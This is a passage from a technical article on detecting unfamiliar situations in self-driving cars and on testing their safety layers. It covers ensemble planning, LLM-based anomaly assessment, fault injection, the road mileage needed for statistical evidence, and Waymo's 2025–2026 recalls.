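$$s(e)=-\max_i\frac{e_i^{\top}e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}.$$

The score is −1 if a stored vector points in exactly the same direction, and it rises as the closest match gets worse. This method needs only one network, but the network's features mainly preserve information that was useful in training. A network that never had to distinguish a real road from a picture of one may give both almost the same features.

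Reconstruction error requires an extra network, an autoencoder, that compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Engineers train it on familiar scenes and use the average difference between input and reconstruction as the score. Small objects can have little effect on this average. If a pedestrian covers 0.2% of an image and the error there is ten times the normal level, the average error rises by only 1.8%, less than it might for a tree with unusual leaves. An autoencoder may also reconstruct an unfamiliar object quite well, which keeps the score low.

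### Choosing a threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets one from familiar examples that the engineers kept out of training. With $n$ such examples and an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order. With 999 examples and $\alpha=1\%$, it is the 990th. A new familiar example then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1%.

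This guarantee doesn't depend on how the score works, but the new example must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Consecutive video frames are so similar that 999 of them contain much less information than 999 separate drives. If engineers calibrate the detector in summer, the false-alarm rate may rise in winter. The guarantee doesn't cover missed alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers would meet the 1% limit but miss almost every unfamiliar situation.

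### Robust imitative planning

An ensemble can also choose the plan. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced robust imitative planning (RIP), which works as follows:

1. Several networks learn from the expert's recorded drives. Each can estimate how likely the expert would be to drive any given plan in the current situation.
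2. While the car drives, every network scores a candidate plan by the logarithm of that likelihood.
3. The planner takes the lowest of these scores, adds a term for ending near the goal, and adjusts the plan in small steps to raise the total.
4. The car follows the resulting plan until the next one is ready.

For a plan $y$ in situation $x$ with goal $G$, the planner therefore looks for

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big].$$

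Here $q_k$ is the likelihood according to network $k$, and $p(G\mid y)$ is high when the plan ends near the goal. The following invented scores show the effect for three plans that come equally close to the goal:

| Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Worst score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Swerve | −7 | −1 | −8 | −8 | 9.6 |
| Brake | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0.2 |

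Network A alone would continue, and network B alone would swerve. RIP brakes because no network gives braking a very low score. This protection fails if all the networks give a dangerous plan a high score.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, also calculates the variance for the chosen plan. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the system requests a plan from an expert, follows it and trains the networks on it. In the example it wouldn't request one, because the networks agree about braking. DAgger queries experts during training, but AdaRIP does so while the car is driving, so a human expert would have to be ready to take over within seconds.

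Filos and colleagues trained RIP on expert drives in CARLA's Town01 and tested it on kinds of road and traffic missing from that town. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation. The "single network" is an earlier planner of the same general type.

| Scene | Runs | Single network | Ensemble, best score | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, worst score |
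|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 64.5 | 62.7 |

The "best score" version chooses the plan with the highest score from any one network. It does no better overall than the single network, so the improvement comes from how RIP combines the scores. Averaging the scores works about as well as using the worst one. The differences are also uncertain. For unusual turns, the worst-score version and the single network are only 13 points apart, with reported standard errors of 14 and 11 points respectively. Even the best version failed on 58% of the roundabout runs.

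The ensemble's performance also depends on the plans available to it. A version that chose from 64 fixed plans ran 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes, but was of little use in unfamiliar ones.

To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact, early enough to stop from city speeds. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. Whether such an alarm is practical also depends on how often it would sound during ordinary driving.

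### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 second of driving in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector that makes one decision per second catches 95% of these seconds with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 seconds it produces 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 100 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.0094,$$

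or about 1 in 106. False alarms come about 36 times an hour, while an unfamiliar second occurs only once every 2.8 hours. In practice false alarms would probably cluster, for example along a street with odd shopfronts, so there would be fewer interruptions but each would last longer.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its original value, with no drop in the detection rate. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires more than 10,000 independent familiar examples. With that threshold, the detector would probably also miss many more unfamiliar seconds.

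The response to an alarm therefore has to be practical to repeat 36 times an hour. Slowing from 10 to 8 m/s for five seconds adds about one second of travel time, or 36 seconds an hour. Larger margins and extra computation are also practical at this rate. Remote assistance is not, because if each call took 30 seconds, one car would need 18 minutes of an operator's time per hour. Emergency stops would be worse, because 36 sudden stops an hour would put the cars behind at constant risk. Before calling an operator or making an emergency stop, the system needs further evidence, such as a failed plan check, an obstacle confirmed by a second sensor or an alarm that persists after the car has slowed down.

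### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Many correct alarms also need no response. In the tests by Bulat and colleagues, every driving network drove past a dog house and a trampoline without trouble because there was plenty of room. Conversely, turning left into too short a gap in oncoming traffic is dangerous even if the junction looks ordinary.

A more useful detector would flag whatever harms the driving task. RIP partly does this, because it measures how much the networks disagree about a plan. An odd building beside the road doesn't affect its score if all the networks still agree on where to drive. Another approach is to detect anything unusual first and then check whether it affects driving.

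*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that detects unfamiliar situations for drones and vehicles. An object detector produces a text description of the scene, and a small language model converts it into a feature vector. AESOP compares this vector with stored vectors from normal operation and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that 95% of the normal examples pass, which means about 5% of familiar observations trigger an alarm. At one observation per second, that would be 180 false alarms an hour, but an alarm only starts a slower assessment by a large language model.

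For driving, the listed anomalies include a traffic light being carried on a truck, while an aeroplane in the sky is irrelevant to the task. The test of the assessment used written descriptions of air taxi flights. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The rates for Llama 2, a much smaller model, were 52% and 46%, hardly better than chance.

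If GPT-4's rates applied to the driving example, 3.6 of the 36 false alarms an hour would lead to a fallback, and about 1 fallback in 13 would be justified. That would be a large improvement, but still too many false alarms if the fallback is an emergency stop. GPT-4's assessment would also miss 11% of the real dangers that the detector had caught.

### Keeping options open while a language model decides

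The car may lose its escape routes while it waits for the language model's assessment. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s must stop within 40 metres to use a lay-by, and the assessment takes three seconds. If the car keeps its speed while it waits, it covers 30 metres and then needs another 12.5 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it misses the lay-by. If it brakes at 1 m/s² while it waits and then at 4 m/s², it can stop within about 32 metres.

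AESOP uses an optimiser that plans one trajectory to each possible refuge. The trajectories must be identical for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the vehicle drives this shared part, so every refuge is still within reach when the answer arrives.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the refuge that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning a recovery only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the decision, so a wrong decision would still count as a success if the drone carried it out.

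The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay on drone hardware, GPT-4's step-by-step answers took 18.9 seconds on average. A car at 10 m/s would travel 189 metres in that time. Newer models may answer faster, but the method needs an upper limit on the delay, and a poor network connection could push the delay past that limit. For a car in traffic, the shared part of the plans might have to end in a stop.

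### Preparing fallbacks in advance

AESOP's refuges are fixed in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for new ones during normal operation. It uses slow models to find refuges, such as an empty road shoulder, and to list general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a separate monitor triggers an alarm, FORTRESS plans a route that avoids these dangers and leads to one of the refuges. If no safe route exists, it tries another refuge.

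FORTRESS decides whether a location is dangerous by comparing a text description of it with a list of dangers. It uses descriptions of safe scenes to set a conformal threshold for each danger. A location counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe descriptions are. In one test, the method could recognise a person on a ladder as dangerous while treating a ladder alone as safe. But false alarms can add up across dangers, so with ten dangers and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the method could reject up to 10% of safe locations.

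On invented descriptions of road scenes, the best version recognised 83% of unsafe scenes and 98% of safe ones. Its average of 90% was slightly better than the 86% of o4-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description directly. However, that version used the text-comparison model that happened to work best for road scenes. The same model averaged only 66% on data from a legged robot in a room under construction, where another model reached 90%. An engineer would have to choose a text-comparison model before knowing which unfamiliar scenes the car will meet.

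Preparing in advance removes most of the delay. On a drone, finding places to land took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, but both happened before any alarm. After an alarm, judging safety took 11 milliseconds and planning a route took 1.3 seconds on average. A car at 10 m/s would travel 13 metres during that planning, so it would still need a faster layer that can brake immediately. Ganai and colleagues tested the complete system only on drones, and its fallback places don't move. They leave merging into a lane of moving traffic to future work.

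### Predicting the consequences of an action

A system can also estimate danger directly by predicting the effects of each possible action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes such a method. A program suggests 8 or 16 actions, and a network predicts their effects up to two seconds ahead, including the probability of a collision. A fixed safety check removes every action that breaks its limits, and the robot takes the best-scoring action that remains. If none remains, the robot stops, backs up, plans again or calls for a person. A wrong prediction can lead the robot to choose poorly among the permitted actions, but it can't make the safety check accept a forbidden one.

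The predicted probabilities need to be calibrated. If the network assigns a 10% collision risk to many actions, about 10% of them should end in a collision. If it assigned those same actions a 2% risk, they would pass a 5% risk limit.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the method completed 7 percentage points more tasks than the safety check alone. It also completed 3 points more than a version that only ranked the actions, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of collisions that weren't predicted fell from 21% to 14%. The paper describes this as a comparison "at matched recall", which can't be literally correct, because recall is the share of collisions predicted, which rose from 79% to 86%. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and none involved driving.

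For a car, the predicted future has to change when the planned action changes. Recorded driving makes this hard to learn, because a network can usually infer the driver's next action from the car's past motion. It could therefore predict the recorded future well while almost ignoring the action it receives, and would then predict nearly the same future for braking and accelerating. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) tests networks that predict which parts of a future camera image will be road, cars and so on. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the correct action improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points over a network that received no action, but a wrong action reduced it by up to 23.2 points, so the networks did use the action. One of two designs with similar accuracy depended on the action 1.6 times as strongly as the other, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them.

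*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses this kind of prediction in CARLA. Its network predicts what would happen over the next 2.5 seconds if the car strictly followed its navigation instruction, which can reveal a conflict with surrounding traffic before the car acts.

### Adapting the network while it drives

Instead of slowing down or handing over control, a system can try to adjust the network to the new conditions. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, do this without an expert. After each new camera frame, their method makes a small update:

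1. It compares the car's actual position with the position that the network had predicted from the previous frame.
2. It also measures how uncertain the network is about the objects it detects.
3. It changes a few scaling parameters to reduce both the position error and the uncertainty.
4. It limits how far these parameters can move from their recent average.
5. It keeps the change only if the network would now have predicted the car's position more accurately.

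An update takes 20 milliseconds on average and changes about 0.01% of the parameters. The paper reports 0.11%, but the percentage calculated from its own parameter counts, such as 30,208 out of 131.8 million for UniAD, is about ten times lower.

The table shows some of the results. The position errors are averages over plans of up to three seconds.

| Network and change in conditions | Measure | Original conditions | New conditions | After adapting |
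|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, severe camera noise | Collision rate | 0.29% | 0.95% | 0.72% |
| UniAD, severe camera noise | Position error | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 1.25 m |
| DiffusionDrive, severe camera noise | NAVSIM score | 88.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| SparseDrive, from Boston to One-North in Singapore | Position error | 0.61 m | 1.06 m | 0.90 m |
| SparseDrive, from Boston to Holland Village in Singapore | Position error | 0.61 m | 1.32 m | 1.25 m |

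Under severe camera noise, adapting reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions across six networks. UniAD still collided about two and a half times as often as it did with clear images.

Most of these tests are open-loop, which probably favours the method. A human drove the recorded car, so comparing the network's prediction with the car's actual position compares it with what a human did. When the network drives, the car goes roughly where the network planned, so the prediction and the position will usually agree even if the plan was bad. The comparison then provides much less information.

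Fang and colleagues also tested five networks in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe camera noise. The driving score rose for all five, but only two completed more routes. SimLingo completed six instead of four, and a version of TCP completed three instead of two. SparseDriveV2 still collided on eight of the ten routes. The researchers reported the best-scoring configuration where they had tried several, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

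Adapting can also make driving worse. When the method used only the position comparison, UniAD's position error fell but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. Without the final step, which rejects unhelpful updates, the collision rate was 0.96%. When the measured position and heading had large errors, the method learned from a wrong target. UniAD's position error then stayed at about 4 metres, although its collision rate still fell.

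Updating the network to reduce its uncertainty can make it more confident about an object it has misidentified, and an alarm based on that uncertainty would then fail to trigger. Changing the parameters can also shift the internal features that engineers used to calibrate a distance threshold. The detector and the plan check should therefore run on a separate, unchanged copy of the perception software, and the alarm should stay active while the network adapts.

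## Testing the combined system in simulation and on public roads

A driving network and its safety layer affect each other, so engineers have to test them together even if each has passed its own tests. For example, if the layer stops the car half a metre from the lane centre, it can cause a distribution shift, because the network then has to plan from a position the expert may never have been in.

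### Running every scenario three times

To find out what each part contributes, engineers can run every scenario with three versions of the system:

1. The network alone.
2. The safety layer with a trivial planner, which follows the lane at a constant speed.
3. The network and the layer together.

All three versions drive the same familiar and shifted routes, paired as in Fail2Drive. The trivial planner does nothing to avoid collisions, so its results show how much protection the layer provides by itself. Pek and Althoff ran a similar test on a real car by sending their layer random steering and acceleration commands.

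The following invented results for 100 shifted routes include a parked car for comparison:

| Version | Routes with a collision | Routes completed safely | Hard braking per route | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Network alone | 30 | 62 | 0.5 | – |
| Layer with trivial planner | 9 | 31 | 1.8 | 24% |
| Network with layer | 10 | 60 | 0.9 | 6% |

The parked car never hits anything and gives a perfectly smooth ride, so a comparison that left out progress would rank it first. The layer prevents two thirds of the network's collisions, but it raises the number of routes on which the car neither crashes nor finishes from 8 to 30. The car has about as few collisions when the layer is paired with the trivial planner as when it is paired with the network, so the network adds little safety in this example. The network does nearly double the number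 of completed routes, and the layer intervenes much less often. If the car had collided on 25 routes with the trivial planner, that would indicate that the layer depends on the network to keep the car out of difficult positions, and therefore protects least where the network drives worst.

Totals also don't show what happened on individual routes. A fall from 30 collisions to 10 could mean that the layer prevented 20 and caused none, or that it prevented 25 and caused 5. Because every version drives the same routes, engineers can compare the results route by route and study the new collisions. They can also check whether a small gain could be due to chance. If a layer prevents 7 collisions and causes 3, for example, there would be a 34% chance of a split at least that uneven even if the layer were equally likely to prevent or cause a collision.

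An intervention rate doesn't show whether the interventions were necessary. To check this in simulation, engineers can return to the step at which the safety layer intervened, switch the layer off and let the network continue. If the network drives safely in nearly all repeats, the intervention was unnecessary. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates false rejections and the limits of its fallback as well as the success rate. Its tests corrupt high-level commands, for example by making the vehicle skip a checkpoint or cross a restricted area, so a plan can be wrong even if it avoids every collision.

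### Injecting faults

A simulator often gives the safety layer a more accurate description of the scene than it would get on the road. In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt that description or the computation behind it. *FaultGene* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software runs on real computing hardware while a simulator supplies the traffic. The tests delay sensor data, drop frames, misalign sensors and flip single bits in the processors.

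A sensor misaligned by only 1° places a pedestrian 50 metres ahead 0.87 metres to the side of their true position, so the system may wrongly locate them outside the car's planned path. Engineers should also delete real objects from the list of detected objects and add false ones, since a safety layer that doesn't react to a missing object may overreact to a false one. To test the effect of wrong predictions, they can supply the system with a prediction that every vehicle will keep its speed, then make one brake hard or turn across the road.

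Engineers can test timing by adding a delay and increasing it in small steps until the system fails. Suppose a stopped van comes into view 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 metres, which leaves 7.5 metres, or 0.75 seconds, for detection, planning and the brakes' response. If these normally take 0.3 seconds, the car still stops in time with an extra delay of 0.4 seconds, but with 0.5 seconds it hits the van at 2 m/s. The simulated traffic has to keep moving while the software computes. In the published tests of CLRE and AutoAgent0, the simulator paused during computation, so the results don't measure the danger of a late response.

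The choice of monitor depends on the type of fault. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper on sensors that observe the car's surroundings, comparing different types of sensor can reveal a calibration error, while checking timestamps and frame numbers can reveal missing or outdated data. Because the severity levels in the paper's fault-injection software aren't calibrated, tests with it can show which faults a system is sensitive to, but not how often the system would fail in real driving.

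Engineers should also vary where each fault enters the system. If they delete a pedestrian only from the network's input, the layer should reject the resulting plan. If they delete the pedestrian only from the layer's input, the network may still drive correctly, but the layer can no longer catch its mistakes. Deleting the pedestrian from both inputs shows whether anything else in the vehicle would prevent a collision.

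### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats both the network and the layer that should protect against it. The probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{network fails})\times P(\text{layer fails}\mid\text{network fails}).$$

Suppose the network plans to hit one obstacle in 1,000, and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 such plans when it has a correct object list. If the two failures were independent, the car would hit one obstacle in a million. But if 10% of the network's failures occur because the perception software missed the obstacle, and the layer reads the same object list, the car will hit about one in 10,000. Improving the layer's rules would hardly change that figure, because the missed obstacles would still be absent from the list.

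Fail2Drive contains an example of each kind of failure. In one, TransFuser++ planned to drive into a blocked road even though it had detected a vehicle there. In the other, it planned to drive into a wall it had not detected. A safety layer that shared TransFuser++'s object list could have caught the first plan but not the second.

In simulation, engineers can investigate why the safety layer failed to prevent a collision by rerunning the scenario with the true object list given to the layer and the network's input unchanged. If the car no longer crashes, better perception would have let the layer prevent the collision. If it still crashes, the fault probably lies in the layer's rules, predictions or choice of fallbacks.

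### Separate sensors and software

The usual remedy is to give the safety layer its own sensors and perception software. AutoAgent0's separate detector, which used LiDAR and radar as well as a camera, found the wall. LiDAR measures the distance to a surface regardless of any picture printed on it.

Separate components can still fail together. Heavy rain can impair a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, and two detectors trained on the same recordings may both miss an object that the recordings don't contain. The two systems may also share a map, a clock, a power supply or a computer. Choosing sensors with different weaknesses helps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, recommends combining cameras and LiDAR with radar, partly because radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

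A second detector also creates disagreements that the car has to resolve. Suppose each detector independently misses 1% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent one every 1,000 miles. If either detector can make the car brake, the car misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes unnecessarily twice per 1,000 miles. If both have to agree, false braking almost disappears, but the car misses about 2% of obstacles, twice as many as with one detector.

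In several of Waymo's recent failures on public roads, the car detected a hazard but responded to it wrongly. Better sensing doesn't help in such cases.

### How many miles a road test needs

Road tests expose the system to real sensors and real people, but serious failures are so rare that a short test can show very little. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. After a test without collisions, engineers can rule out at 95% confidence any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is

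$$e^{-\lambda m}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln0.05}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

Vitelli and colleagues drove a little over 150 miles with SafetyNet. If there were no collisions, that distance would rule out only rates above 20 collisions per 1,000 miles, so it is far too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6. The chance of driving 150 miles without a collision is 50% at the simulated rate, and still 22% at 10 per 1,000 miles. A collision-free drive would be strong evidence that the rate is lower than the 91.5 per 1,000 miles simulated for the network without the safety layer, because the chance of no collisions at that rate is about one in a million. However, the road test had safety drivers, who can prevent collisions, so a fair comparison would have to count any collision they prevented.

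The same formula gives a much longer distance for human fatality rates. US roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million vehicle miles, which can be rounded to one.

| Rate to rule out | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|
| 20 collisions per 1,000 miles | 150 |
| 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles | about 650 |
| 1 death per 100 million miles | about 300 million |

One death during the test would raise the last figure to about 470 million miles. If a system's fatality rate were 20% below that of human drivers, proving that it was lower at all would take roughly 7 billion miles. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if none of them had been in a fatal crash, that distance would rule out only rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

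The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs 75 weeks to drive 300 million miles, and the company will have changed its software many times by then. Engineers can use miles driven with older software only to the extent that later changes don't affect the risk. An update can introduce a fault, as one of Waymo's did in 2025.

Less severe events provide statistical evidence sooner because they happen more often. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* claimed that the company's cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. An independent analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled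 in a year as the company added cars.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail often in an unusual situation. A situation that arises once per million miles occurs about 200 times in 200 million miles. If the cars handled all 200 cases without a crash, their crash rate in that situation could still be as high as 1.5%. If the company had changed the relevant software halfway through, only about 100 cases would apply to the current version, and the upper limit would double to 3%. Scenario tests are therefore necessary even for a fleet with a great deal of mileage. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* similarly sets out twelve criteria for approving a release because no single measure is sufficient.

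### Waymo's layer and NVIDIA's two stacks

In December 2025, Waymo described a separate validation layer in the car that verifies the trajectories of a generative driving model. The driving model comes from a larger one, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of the foundation model combines camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and learned features. A slower vision-language model can add a warning about an unusual scene, such as a burning vehicle, even when the lanes are clear. A decoder then predicts the movements of other road users and produces trajectories and signals for validating them. The smaller models in the car have the same structure.

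If the decoder overlooks or misinterprets something, the trajectory and the signal used to validate it could therefore both be wrong. In its August 2026 account, Waymo calls the layer "independent" but also "AI-based". The layer checks every plan against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning and methods inspired by generative AI. Learned checks may recognise dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but they may also fail in situations unlike their training data. Waymo doesn't say in either account whether the layer has its own perception, what data trained it or how often it rejects a plan, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving model's weakness it shares.

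Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and the Critic, a program that searches driving records for mistakes, from the same foundation model. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual road closure, the car may drive into it, the simulator may never generate it, and the Critic may not report the mistake. Waymo also relies on expert judgement and on reports from riders and local communities, which can reveal errors that all three programs miss.

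NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning software. The second system could detect an object that the network missed, but NVIDIA doesn't specify which sensors the two share or how the car chooses between their plans. The rule for choosing matters as much as the certificate, because a certified system that can only brake may leave the car stuck, while one that can also take over the driving needs to plan well itself. When NVIDIA announced its Halos safety system in March 2025, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on self-driving cars, argued that end-to-end systems rule out the traditional approach of designing and verifying each component separately. That is a good reason to add a second system that engineers can verify one component at a time.

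### The case for end-to-end driving

Some developers expect to rely mainly on learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these networks can reason like people. Tesla uses only cameras.

An object list contains only what its designers thought to include, so it may have no entry for a police officer's gesture, a pedestrian's glance or the depth of a puddle. A network that receives the whole image can learn to use all of these. It can also learn from every new drive without an engineer writing another rule. A system that doesn't need detailed maps or expensive sensors would be cheaper and might expand to new cities faster.

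Separate checks also have drawbacks. SafetyNet made passive driving 29.5% more common, and a badly chosen rule can block a manoeuvre that the network planned correctly. Waymo has moved closer to its competitors' approach. It now uses a few large models because its many specialised modules became too hard to maintain, and it passes learned features as well as object lists between components.

Waymo nevertheless rejects purely end-to-end driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo hasn't published the comparison behind this claim, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of test data. An end-to-end network can also run with a safety layer, as SparseDriveV2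 did in the AutoAgent0 tests, so the disagreement is partly about how much authority a separate check should have.

A fair comparison would use the three-version test to run an end-to-end system with and without a separate check on the same unfamiliar scenarios. Road records can't replace this comparison. They contain far more about Waymo's failures than its competitors' failures, partly because Waymo drives so many miles without a human driver. The Los Angeles Times also reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, but opening an investigation doesn't establish that the car is unsafe.

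### Failures on public roads

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 describe how a system with a separate validation layer can still respond wrongly to unusual situations:

| Recall filed or reported | Vehicles | Situation | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus | Cars stopped or slowed, then drove on too early |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded road | Cars could slow down for deep water but not stop |
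| July 2026 | 3,871 | Motorway construction zone | Cars gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed motorway lanes | Cars entered the closed lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police hand signals | Cars failed to stay stopped |

Waymo's training data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which of these situations were out-of-distribution for its networks. Stopped school buses, for example, are common in American cities and may have been in the training data.

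#### School buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus fault to an August 2025 change in how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Its cars already had a function that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all affected cars by 17 November 2025, about two months after it had widely released the faulty version.

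This failure also supports part of the case for end-to-end driving, because a change in one module caused an existing function to make the wrong decision. In a modular system, engineers who update the prediction software therefore need to retest the planner and the safety layer, even if they haven't changed either.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote operator whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the operator answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A human fallback can therefore introduce an error when the car's cautious response was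 correct. If the validation layer had accepted the operator's answer as fact, that answer would have misled both the planner and the layer.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported the fault fixed, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The later incidents don't prove that the update failed, because they may have other causes, as the operator's wrong answer shows.

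#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, according to a CNBC report cited in SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026).

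A second water detector wouldn't have helped if it had only confirmed what the car had already detected. The system needed a rule for how certain a safe crossing had to be before the car attempted it. SFist mentions a video of an earlier Waymo car that stopped in traffic for a small puddle, and suggests the newer behaviour may have been an overcorrection. A useful test would therefore vary the water's depth in steps and record both unnecessary stops and attempts to cross water that is too deep.

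Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This restriction reduces external shift, but it depends on a forecast or map identifying the danger in time.

#### Motorway construction zones

Construction zones caused repeated failures. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars in the May incidents gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different remedies because failing to recognise a zone is a perception problem and choosing the wrong priority is a planning problem. A separate check could catch the planning problem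 if it had data showing that the lane was closed.

By the end of June, Waymo had updated its cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. The cars were still involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without injuries or collisions, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These incidents resemble the earlier ones, but the public accounts don't show whether they had the same causes.

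On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. It cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone and another that had tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also suspended driverless motorway service in other states. To test whether a repair works beyond the incidents that prompted it, engineers would need construction zones they hadn't used to develop it, with different signs, cone spacing and surrounding traffic.

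#### A power cut

Waymo's cars can also fail by stopping too often. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote operator a request for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 p.m., however, they sent so many requests that the operators fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

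Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 cars had driven in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. The stops include those caused by ordinary congestion, so these figures don't measure how often the cars needed help at dark signals.

Testing one car at a time can't reveal this kind of failure. Suppose 800 cars each need 30 seconds of help once a day. That is less than seven hours of work in total, which a small team can handle if the requests arrive at different times. If all 800 cars ask within ten minutes, the company needs 40 operators at once. A power cut can make cars across the whole fleet ask for help at the same time, so engineers should test remote assistance with many simultaneous requests and check that the cars can reach a safe place without an answer. Waymo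 has since introduced alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power.

### What the public record omits

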